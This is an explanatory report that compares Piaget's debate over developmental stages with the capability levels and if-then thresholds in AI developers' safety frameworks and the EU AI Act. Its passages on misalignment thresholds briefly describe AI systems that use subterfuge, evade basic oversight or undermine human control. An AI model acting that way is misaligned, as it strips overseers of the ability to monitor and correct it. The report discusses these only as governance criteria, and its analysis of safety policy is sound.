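# Do AI Agents' Capabilities Advance in Stages, and Do Governance Thresholds Need Them To?

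## Stages, levels and thresholds

Companies that build advanced AI systems commonly rank their models by what the models can do, and promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a higher rank. Whether these ranks correspond to stages of development, with a system changing in kind when it moves up, is an open question. Psychologists have argued over a very similar question about children since the first half of the twentieth century. Their debate is the better place to begin because the examples are simpler and both sides have had time to clarify their positions.

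### Piaget's four stages

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking passes through four stages, which Noba's teaching module *Cognitive Development in Childhood* outlines. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about 2, infants know the world by perceiving it and moving about in it. In the preoperational stage, up to 6 or 7, children can use words and drawings to stand for things, but they tend to focus on only one feature of a problem. In the concrete operational stage, up to 11 or 12, they think logically in most situations but still cannot run a fair experiment. For example, a boy who believes that weight determines a pendulum's swing time may hang the heaviest weight on the shortest string, push it hardest, and conclude that he was right. In the formal operational stage, which lasts for the rest of life, people can reason systematically enough to solve the pendulum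 problem.

The ages matter less than the shape of the claim. By a stage Piaget meant a period in which a child reasons in the same way about many problems that look different on the surface. Willingham (2008), in *What Is Developmentally Appropriate Practice?*, describes each of Piaget's stages as a long plateau with little change, followed by a large and rapid shift to the next. Some children go faster than others, but none can skip a stage, because each one builds on the last. Piaget also meant the divisions to be facts about children. According to Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, he regarded them as natural divisions and not as convenient conventions, and likened them to the classification of plants and animals in biology. (He was not consistent about how many there were. In some works he counted three, with no separate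 preoperational stage, which is a little awkward for a natural division.)

In the best-known demonstration, an experimenter shows a child two identical glasses holding the same amount of water, and the child agrees that the amounts are the same. As the child watches, the experimenter pours the water from one glass into a taller, thinner one and asks again. Children below about 7 generally answer that the thin glass now has more, while older children answer that the amount has not changed. Psychologists call the older children's understanding conservation.

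Both children saw the same water poured into a narrower glass. The younger one judges only by the water's height. If she learned to judge height to the millimetre, she would be more confident of the wrong answer, and no further progress in that skill would lead her to the right one. The older one hardly needs to look at the glasses and can give reasons. Macmillan's *Achieving Conservation* lists two: someone could pour the water back, and the water stands higher only because the glass is narrower. UEFAP's *The Concept of Number*, an account of Piaget's experiments, gives "It's only been poured out" as a typical reply. Getting better at judging height would be a change in amount, whereas a change in kind would be a new way of reaching answers, such as the older child's reasoning.

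A stage requires more than one such change, though. On Piaget's account, the new way of reasoning belongs to the child's thinking as a whole, so it should also appear when someone rolls a ball of clay into a sausage or spreads out a row of coins, and in problems that have nothing to do with quantities. The transition should also be short. Piaget described a transition at about five and a half to six, when children waver. They may judge the amount of liquid unchanged when the experimenter pours it into two smaller glasses, but greater when the experimenter pours it into three. Someone who believes in stages sees this wavering as a brief transition between two stable states, while a sceptic sees it as how development always looks up close.

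### The rival view

Sceptics argue instead that thinking grows by small gains in many separate skills. Noba compares gradual development to a tree, which gets a little taller and wider every year, and development in stages to a ladybug, which becomes a different sort of creature when it changes from larva to adult. If children develop like trees, a girl can pass the water task without having entered a new stage. She may have learned to attend to width as well as height, practised pouring drinks, and come to understand better what adults mean by "more". Each of these skills could have developed gradually, and each could be further along in one task than in another.

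In Science News' *Learning in Waves*, the psychologist Robert Siegler contends that children advance in "overlapping waves" of strategies, and that the apparent stages of development vanish on closer inspection. A child has several ways of tackling a problem at any time, some good and some bad, and how often she uses each changes with age. An average over many children could then look like a step even though no child improved in a single step.

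This view still has to explain why stages seem so obvious to parents and teachers. Macmillan's *Development Is Both Continuous and Discontinuous*, a textbook chapter, compares development to a drive across the United States from New York to San Francisco. The green hills of the East look nothing like the dry flats further on, and every driver passes through the regions in the same order. But the land changes gradually, and whether Ohio belongs to the East or the Midwest is a matter of choice. Regions can therefore differ greatly even when the borders between them are arbitrary. Stage names would likewise be informative without marking exact boundaries.

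Piaget's stage theory lost its dominance, and Willingham says bluntly that it "is not right". *Theories of cognitive development* (Barrouillet, 2015) reviews the decline. Among other problems, children turned out to master tasks at quite different ages even when the tasks were supposed to rest on the same mental structure. Many researchers moved to separate theories of memory, language, reasoning and other abilities.

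In *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, Fischer and Bullock (1984) rejected stages "as traditionally defined" but argued that a weaker kind probably exists, in the form of periods of rapid reorganisation across many, though not all, areas of thinking. The neo-Piagetians kept the idea of general stages and looked for other explanations of them. Winstanley tries to rescue stages by allowing them fuzzy boundaries. The Association for Psychological Science's commentary on Piaget's legacy, *The Enduring Influence of Jean Piaget*, reports that stage theories have fallen out of favour in research, but that psychologists still find stages useful for describing the general course of development. A label can therefore remain useful to people who no longer believe it marks a natural division.

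### Agents, levels and commitments

In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program might read the code, make a change, run the tests, and try something else if some still fail. An agent consists of a model, which is the trained network that produces the text and decisions, together with tools, instructions and computing time. The same model can perform well in one setup and badly in another, so what a model can do is hard to define without specifying the setup.

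A capability level is a named band in a scheme that ranks AI systems by what they can do. A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a model has it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes capability thresholds as the points where particular abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of these policies, lists twelve developers that have published one.

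The promise attached to such a line is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a given capability threshold, the developer will apply given safeguards. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, adds that the developer will delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready, which gives the promise its force. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce one. Part of the appeal is that someone who expects a dangerous ability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both sign, since the second person thinks the promise will require little beyond the testing.

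Suppose a company writes: "If our agent can carry out a payment fraud from start to finish, without human help, in at least half of its test runs, we will verify the identity of every customer, monitor the agent while it works, and store the model where outsiders cannot steal it. We will not release it until we have done all this." The ability described in the first sentence is the capability threshold, and the three measures are the safeguards.

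That wording applies whether the ability arrives suddenly or gradually. An agent that went from 2% to 60% between consecutive versions would trigger the promise, and so would one that had improved by a point at a time over years. The company also had to choose the figure of one half. It will treat an agent that succeeds in 49% of its runs very differently from one that succeeds in 51%, even though the two are almost equally capable.

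### Three questions

Arguments about AI thresholds often run together three questions that have separate answers.

The first question is whether measured performance jumps, meaning that a score changes by a large amount over a short span of time, training or model size. The answer can depend on how often someone measures it. In Macmillan's example, children's height seems to rise smoothly when measured every six months, but daily measurements show occasional "growth days" with many days of no growth in between.

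A separate question is whether a jump in scores reflects a discontinuity in whatever produces them. A discontinuity here means a change between two separate stable states, with no stable state in between. Very young babies make stepping movements when an adult holds them upright with their feet on the floor, and at about two months they suddenly stop. Macmillan explains that the babies' weight gradually outgrows the strength of their legs until they can no longer lift them, so the sudden stop does not mean that something in the nervous system has switched off.

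The last question is whether a governance threshold needs either of these. It concerns rules and their purpose, so measurements of children or AI agents alone could not answer it.

Heating water shows how the answers can differ. Water warms gradually from 20 degrees Celsius to 90, but a test strip that turns red at 60 shows a sudden change. At 100 degrees, under ordinary pressure, the water boils. This is a real discontinuity, because liquid and steam are separate states with nothing stable between them. A thermometer would not show a jump, because the temperature stops rising while the water boils away, but the volume does jump. The boiling point would still be the wrong safety limit for a hot tap. Skin burns well below it, so the limit has to be set at a temperature where the water itself does not change abruptly.

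The risk of a stroke rises with blood pressure, with no sudden jump at the level where doctors begin treatment. Doctors still need a threshold because they have to decide whether to prescribe tablets to each patient.

Legal adulthood goes further still. Nobody's judgement matures overnight, but in many countries people gain the full right to vote and to sign contracts on their eighteenth birthday. The law alone creates this jump, and it uses age, which any clerk can check, as a stand-in for judgement rather than a measure of it.

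In medicine and law, at least, a threshold can be useful even if what it measures changes gradually. That doesn't show that AI thresholds can be useful too. Doctors chose their blood pressure threshold using long records of what happened to patients at each pressure, and nobody has such records for an ability that no model has had before.

### Why somebody has to draw a line

Developers need thresholds because safeguards come in packages and cannot be added a little at a time for each small gain in ability. Protecting a model from theft by a determined criminal group takes specialist staff and controlled access to the machines, and a partial system may protect nothing, since thieves will exploit whatever is missing. Checking customers and monitoring agents also take people and procedures that a company has to prepare well in advance. The Carnegie Endowment counts help with this preparation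 among the benefits of if-then commitments, because a company that has written down what it must have in place, and at what point, can plan and hire for it. Because safeguards come in packages, someone also has to decide when to switch from one to the next. Switching too early adds unnecessary cost and delay, and switching too late leaves a dangerous model with the protections meant for a harmless one.

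Whether abilities jump matters for that decision even if a threshold needs no natural boundary. Developers usually cannot test for a dangerous ability directly, because it would be unsafe, for example, to let a volunteer build a weapon to see whether an AI system helped. They test on easier tasks instead, and the Carnegie Endowment recommends a buffer, so that safeguards begin when results suggest the ability is near. This buffer, or safety margin, is the distance below a capability threshold at which safeguards or closer testing begin. If agents improve in small steps, a narrow margin and occasional tests will give enough warning. If an agent can cross the whole margin between two tests, developers may not detect the danger until the model has passed the threshold.

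## How AI capability levels are defined and what they trigger

To judge whether AI capability levels could be stages, we need to know what they measure. There is no agreed unit for what an AI system can do, so the people who write level schemes have measured quite different things, such as how a system ranks against humans, how much it would help a criminal, or how much computing went into training it.

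### Levels that carry no duties

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a scale called *Levels of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of what people do with their minds.) An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The researchers separately classed systems as narrow or general, depending on whether they perform at that level on one task or a wide range of tasks. They rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging.

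The gap in scores between percentiles depends on how much people differ. Suppose skilled adults take a test marked out of 100, and the median score is 70, the 90th percentile 74 and the 99th percentile 77. An AI system that gains five points with each version might score 66, 71, 76 and 81. After many versions below "competent", it would climb three levels in three versions, although its improvement never sped up. If skilled adults' scores varied more widely, the same steady progress would take much longer to climb those three levels.

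OpenAI has a scale that looks more like Piaget's. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff five levels: chatbots, reasoners that solve problems as well as educated people do, agents that can act for a user over several days, innovators that help with invention, and systems that do the work of a whole organisation. Each level is a different kind of activity, so moving up sounds like a change in kind. But an AI system can apparently skip a level, which a child in Piaget's theory cannot. AlphaFold has been useful to scientists for years and cannot hold a conversation, so it arguably reached the fourth level without passing the first. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had only its own general-purpose models in mind, but then the list is a forecast of the order in which those models will learn to do things, which is a weaker claim than Piaget's.

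Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of autonomy for agents, based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A company can move an agent from the fourth level to the fifth by removing the button the user presses to approve each action, without making the agent more capable.

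No developer has to do anything when a system moves up one of these scales.

### Three frameworks with consequences

The best-known schemes that do carry duties come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it.

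Anthropic's original 2023 policy used a series of ascending "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, and applied the term to both models and the safeguards they needed. In October 2024 the company restricted the term to safeguards, so that it could match particular protections to particular abilities. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below, explaining that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

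This is the most direct statement about stages in any of the three frameworks, and it counts against the idea of stages. But Anthropic denied only that dangerous abilities arrive together, as they would if a model entered a new general stage. A single ability could still appear abruptly. Anthropic also made the remark in a changelog, to explain why keeping the old promise would have been needlessly complicated, and gave no measurements with it.

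Another change shows how much these thresholds depend on judgements of danger. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a certain level of ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later it turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because it no longer thought a model at that level would need those safeguards. Anthropic made the change after learning more about the threat, without any new findings about how the ability develops.

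OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: a High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical capability could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A capability can reach the Critical level through gradual improvement, even though the definitions seem to separate a change in amount from a change in kind. The Critical level requires a new route to harm, and a series of small improvements can open one even if the last improvement is no different from the others.

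Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets a "Critical Capability Level" at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Every Critical Capability Level has "level 1" in its name, but Google has not defined a level 2 for any of them, so the number doesn't indicate a place in a sequence.

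The companies disagree on which abilities need a threshold. Google has a Critical level, which it calls exploratory, for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework.

### Added help to an attacker

Many misuse thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Google has a similar level for models that give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so increase expected harm "at severe scale".

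Uplift is a difference, so it depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose 100 novices try a harmless stand-in for a laboratory task with only books and a search engine, and 5 succeed. Another 100 use the new model as well, and 20 succeed, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. If the first group could also use last year's AI models, perhaps 17 of them would succeed, and the same new model's uplift would be only 3 points.

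Google compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines like these are especially important if abilities grow gradually. If testers compared each model only with the one before, every model might add a little help and none would reach the threshold, however much help they added in total.

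Anthropic's higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" currently needed to develop them. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, this team could complete a project that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic is fairly specific about the people involved, but neither company gives a figure for how much help a model must provide to cross the threshold.

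A model reaches Google's threshold for cyberattacks if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. A model that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $100 billion adds $100 million of expected harm. The probability depends partly on how many people want to attack and how well targets such as banks and hospitals defend themselves, so an unchanged model could reach the threshold if defences weakened. In this respect, Google's threshold is close to a risk threshold, which is defined by the likelihood and size of harm rather than by what a model can do.

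### Named tasks and jobs

Other thresholds describe work that a system can do largely by itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at this level, the first model to reach it.

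Testers can assess this more directly than uplift, because they can watch an agent attempt it without comparing groups of people. They still have to judge degree. An agent might break into two of ten well-protected systems this year and six next year, and someone has to decide when that counts as "many". Working without guidance is also a matter of degree, since an agent may need a hint every hour at first, then every day, then hardly ever.

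Anthropic and Google each have a threshold for when AI could replace their own researchers. Anthropic's applies when its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Google's applies when a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI, for about the same cost as the team. Because both definitions include cost, cheaper computing could move a model past either threshold even if its capabilities stayed the same.

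Some thresholds depend even less on the model alone. One of Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A company could move an existing model over this threshold by giving it more access to sensitive assets. Google's corresponding Tracked level requires a model to understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Whether a model reaches this level therefore depends partly on how good Google's tests are.

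### The rate of AI progress

A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research is enough to cross Anthropic's research threshold, even if a model can't replace all of the company's researchers. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is either the rate it would have expected anyway or the best it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, whichever is faster. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

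Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, each year developers use three times as much computing and their methods become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain. These gains multiply, so two normal years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve that in one year.

Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily double the rate of progress. They may, for example, still have to wait just as long for computers to run their experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that doubling the rate relative to what would have happened without AI does not count, because progress might simply stay steady. For example, AI tools might keep progress at its old rate when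 it would otherwise have slowed to half that.

The threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. Of all the thresholds, this one comes closest to a claim about a natural break, because a process that feeds on itself can behave very differently once it gets going. But the theory doesn't imply that this must happen at exactly double the old rate, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change would also be in the pace of a whole research effort, and the individual agents doing the research might have improved only a little.

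Google's threshold applies once someone has used a model to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Taken literally, this means Google can confirm that the threshold has been met only after the acceleration has happened, while Anthropic can act on what it expects.

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses training computation, which is much easier to count. The authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce any serious risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can impose the same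 duties on a model below the threshold.

Engineers estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10^25 and is over the limit, though the extra trillion tokens are unlikely to make it a different kind of system.

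A developer can do this sum before training starts, without any argument about whether testing showed everything the model can do. But the sum only measures the computing used in training, which is an imperfect guide to the model's abilities. If methods became three times as efficient in a year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could build an equally able model with a third of the computing. Better tools can also make a finished model a more capable agent without adding to the count. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses 10^26, ten times as much.

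| Type of line | What it measures | What crossing it triggers | Do its authors claim a natural break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human percentile | Rank among skilled adults | Nothing | No; the lines are at round percentiles |
| Named task or job | Whether a system can do certain work largely by itself | OpenAI's Critical level: safeguards even during development. Replacing researchers: very strong security at Google; security projects, monitoring and outside review at Anthropic | No; OpenAI's "unprecedented" refers to routes to harm |
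| Added help to an attacker | The difference a model makes to what people can do | Measures against misuse and theft | No |
| Rate of AI progress | How fast AI is improving, compared with the past | Much the same as replacing researchers, with a lower security level at Google | Partly; Anthropic wants to catch the start of a self-reinforcing process |
| Training compute | Calculations used in training | Legal duties to notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | No; the Commission can change the figure |

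### From crossing a line to acting on it

OpenAI's two capability levels differ in when safeguards have to be ready. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model with High capability needs them before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

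Google requires a safety case before it releases a model at a Critical level. This is an assessable argument that Google has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. Google also recommends a degree of protection against theft for each Critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends level 2 with additional protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that can replace research teams. These recommendations weigh the danger against the drawbacks of tighter security. Google doesn't recommend a higher level for cyberattacks, partly because defenders could adapt to a stolen model and partly because tighter security would slow innovation. It may also accept weaker security if other companies'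 models have similar abilities and no better protection.

Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the Critical levels as a safety margin. They are meant to give warning that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. Experts then examine how close the model is. If it is far away and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, but the company abandoned the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

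Anthropic has changed the consequences of its thresholds the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it still publicly promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. This was an if-then commitment, and it included the delay that the Carnegie Endowment considers part of such commitments.

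In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for all developers. A table in the policy lists both alongside the thresholds. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally", mainly because a careful developer that stopped alone might leave the field to careless ones.

The difference between the columns is largest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models reach this threshold be able to argue convincingly that no one, from the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, to even a leading state, could steal or misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models for misalignment, and publish reports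 that outsiders review. A developer could carry out all of these substantial measures and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

The two columns nearly match for the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and responses, checks on trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and measures against theft. It expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry. Anthropic found it too rigid to list the required controls for future models in advance, so it now describes what a developer should be able to show.

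Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that reach the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and cannot make the case, though Anthropic may still choose to pause.

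## What would show that a stage is real

Most of the companies do not claim that their capability levels mark natural breaks, but a line drawn for convenience could still happen to fall on one. Finding out whether it does takes a test that only a real stage would pass. Piaget proposed five criteria for his stages, but most of them proved too easy to pass.

### Piaget's criteria and Flavell's

*The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) reviews all five criteria. Piaget relied most on invariant sequence, and would not speak of stages unless abilities appeared in the same order in every culture. Children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva, but they had to grasp simpler spatial ideas first, such as one thing being inside another.

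Cognitive structure is the requirement that one system of mental operations underlies the main things a child can do at a given stage. Piaget described these systems with algebra. In one of his problems, a snail sits on a strip of card on a table. The snail can crawl left or right, and the card can slide left or right, so there are four operations: change nothing, reverse the snail, reverse the card, or reverse both. Doing any operation twice cancels it, and reversing the snail and then the card is the same as reversing both. Piaget reported that children cannot combine the two movements until adolescence, and he took this system of four operations to be one of the structures of the formal operational stage.

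Piaget used "integration" to mean that each stage absorbs the one before. For example, a child who knows that the amount of water stays the same when it is poured into a different glass must already know that things still exist when she can't see them. Consolidation means that each stage completes some abilities while preparing for the next. Equilibration means that thinking settles into a balance, which holds for a while and then gives way to a more stable one. Piaget never said what we should observe if this were true, but it seems to require spurts of new abilities with quieter periods in between.

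In 1971 the American psychologist John Flavell asked what people commit themselves to when they call something a stage. He identified four properties: the change must be in kind, and the new abilities must form an organised whole, arrive abruptly, and arrive at the same time (which psychologists call concurrence).

Abruptness and concurrence are the easiest of these to check, and children's development mostly showed neither. Brainerd reports general agreement by 1978 that the skills of a stage develop smoothly and gradually. Children also master different tasks from the same stage at quite different ages.

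Data can also seem to show concurrence where there is none. In a commentary published with Brainerd's paper, Kurt Fischer described a study of children aged 2 to 7 in which skill at classifying objects had a correlation of 0.88 with shoe size, where 1 would be a perfect match. Any two things that grow with age will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The same problem arises with AI models, because newer ones are better at most things. A proper test has to check whether two abilities change at the same time, which is a much stricter requirement than correlation.

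### When a stage explains nothing

Brainerd objected to psychologists using stages as explanations, but had no objection to stages as descriptions. He began by separating three uses of the word "stage".

Sometimes a stage is only a metaphor and refers to nothing measurable. More often it is a description, as in Piaget's stages of number. At first, children cannot match two rows of objects one to one. Then they can, but they think the match is lost when someone spreads out one row. Finally, they know that the match survives. These behaviours are definite and observable, but someone else could divide the same development into two stages or five and be just as correct.

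To count as explanatory, a stage must describe behaviour that changes with age and name a cause of the change, and there must be a way to measure that cause separately from the behaviour. Without a separate measurement, Brainerd argues, the explanation is circular. For example, a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb, and a psychoanalyst replies that he is in the oral stage. If the only evidence for the oral stage is that the boy sucks things, the reply restates his behaviour without explaining it.

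Salamander embryos are a better example. One biologist divided the development of their movements into five stages, from the first muscle contractions to swimming, and tied each stage to events in the nervous system. Researchers can examine the nerves without watching the embryo move, so it is informative to say that an embryo contracts because it is in a particular stage.

Explanations of what AI agents can do can be circular in the same way. Saying that an agent finished a two-day programming job because it has reached level 3 explains nothing if level 3 just means being able to finish such jobs. To explain the result, researchers would have to find what changed in the model, its training or its tools, and measure that change without using the job scores.

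Piaget had named some general causes of development, but he had not tied them to particular stages or said how to measure them. Brainerd read the five criteria as a way around this problem. If behaviours met the criteria, some common cause must underlie the stage, even if nobody yet knew what it was.

Cognitive structure cannot show that a stage is real, because the structure may belong to the problem and not to the child. In the coin task, an experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows, so one can change nothing, reverse what happens to one row, reverse what happens to the other, or reverse both. These changes have the same algebra as those in the snail and card problem, yet children pass the coin task years before adolescence. Thomas Berndt, another commentator, answered that a child can pass by thinking only that someone could push the coins back together, which doesn't require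 combining anything. He is probably right about the coins, but his reply depends on how children actually think about the task, which can't be determined from the algebra.

Brainerd thought equilibration was the only criterion that would convince a careful investigator that a stage is real. If development came in spurts and plateaus, that would suggest a shared cause, just as hormones cause the growth spurt at puberty. But he thought the evidence was against this pattern.

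### Orders that hold by definition

Invariant sequence seems to be the strongest criterion. If children everywhere acquire abilities in the same order, whatever their schooling, then something in the children probably fixes that order.

The tests themselves may fix the order in which abilities appear. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a child who can multiply must be able to add. If you test a thousand children, you should find some who can do neither, some who can only add, and some who can do both, but none who can only multiply. This result would not be evidence about how the mind develops. Brainerd calls such an order a measurement sequence, in which each item consists of the previous one plus something new. He thought many of Piaget's sequences were of this kind. The same objection applies to integration and consolidation, because in practice they also predict that one ability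 will come before another.

The definitions in a scheme of capability levels can easily create a sequence in the measurements. Suppose a company defines Level 1 as helping a novice make a known weapon, and Level 2 as doing that and also helping an expert design a new one. It tests forty models. Some reach neither level, some reach only Level 1, some reach both, and none reaches Level 2 alone. No model could have reached Level 2 alone, because Level 2 includes Level 1 by definition, so the result isn't evidence of a law of AI development.

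The ladder could also mislead people who rely on it. A model that gives terse, highly technical answers might be very useful to an expert and useless to a novice. It would rank below Level 1, although it meets the more dangerous half of Level 2. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds avoid this because the higher one does not mention novices. A model could in principle cross the higher threshold first, so the order in which models cross them would be a real finding.

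Brainerd thought research on measurement sequences had some value. If someone passes the later test in such a sequence but fails the earlier one, one of the tests must be wrong. For an AI agent, the earlier test is probably at fault, perhaps because the agent refused the task or the testers gave it poor tools.

Several commentators thought Brainerd had made measurement sequences sound too easy to recognise. Berndt pointed out that a child could memorise the multiplication tables before learning to add. Whether multiplication contains addition depends on how the child multiplies, which cannot be worked out by logic alone. Fischer reported that preschool children in his laboratory managed a pretend story with three independent dolls before they managed one with two. Flavell, who had made much the same point about sequences some years earlier, suspected that whichever order children followed,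 someone would afterwards "prove" that no other was possible.

This is a good reply, and it applies more strongly to AI than to children. A model whose training data included the answers is like the child who memorised the tables, and it may pass a "later" test without the skills that a person would need. So the order is certain only where the definition explicitly includes the lower level, as in the invented ladder above, and in other cases somebody has to check whether it holds.

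Critics also objected to the demand for a separately measured cause. Robert Ennis noted that atoms and genes explained a great deal before anyone could measure them independently. Marcel Kinsbourne argued that a stage is useful if it predicts which other things a child will be able to do. For example, a girl's success on the water task would help us predict how she does on the tasks with clay and coins.

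Brainerd probably asked for too much, since most useful concepts in a young science would fail his test. But the replies don't refute a weaker requirement, that a stage should predict something besides the behaviour used to place a child in it. A capability level that is based on programming tasks and predicts only programming scores fails even this weaker requirement.

### How smooth causes can produce a jump

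Van Der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise cognitive development*, looked for a common set of tests in catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about sudden changes that arise from gradual ones. (A "catastrophe" in this sense need not be a disaster.)

*Complex systems research in Psychology*, a textbook van der Maas wrote much later, illustrates the idea with a business card. If you hold the card by its top and bottom edges and push it sideways, it bends smoothly and springs back when you let go. If you first squeeze the edges together so that the card bows to the left, a gentle push to the right has little effect. As you push harder, the card suddenly snaps across, even though the forces on it change smoothly throughout. It stays there when you stop pushing, and you have to push it well to the left to bring it back.

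The simplest mathematical model with this behaviour is the cusp. van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, write its resting points as the solutions of

X³ − aX − b = 0

For the card, X is its position, a is the squeeze and b is the sideways push. For children, X is performance on conservation tasks, where zero is the score expected from guessing. A young child who always picks the taller glass scores well below zero, because that rule gives wrong answers more often than guessing would.

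Two forces act on the child: how misleading the glasses look and her cognitive capacity. Roughly, a is the sum of the two and b is capacity minus misleadingness. So a is large when both forces are strong, and b shows which is stronger.

If a = 3 and b = 0, the two pulls are strong and evenly matched. The equation becomes X³ − 3X = 0, or X(X² − 3) = 0, which has three solutions: −1.73, 0 and 1.73. X changes at a rate of −(X³ − aX − b), which here is 3X − X³. At X = 0.1 the rate is about +0.3, so a child slightly above zero moves further up. Likewise, a child slightly below zero moves further down, so zero is unstable. At 1.6 the rate is about +0.7 and at 1.8 it is about −0.4, so a child near 1.73 moves back towards it from either side. The child will settle either at −1.73, giving wrong answers consistently, or at 1.73, giving right ones, and the values of a and b do not determine which.

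If b rises to 3 and a stays the same, the equation becomes X³ − 3X − 3 = 0, which has only one real solution, about 2.10. The low resting point has gone, so any child in this position will end up conserving.

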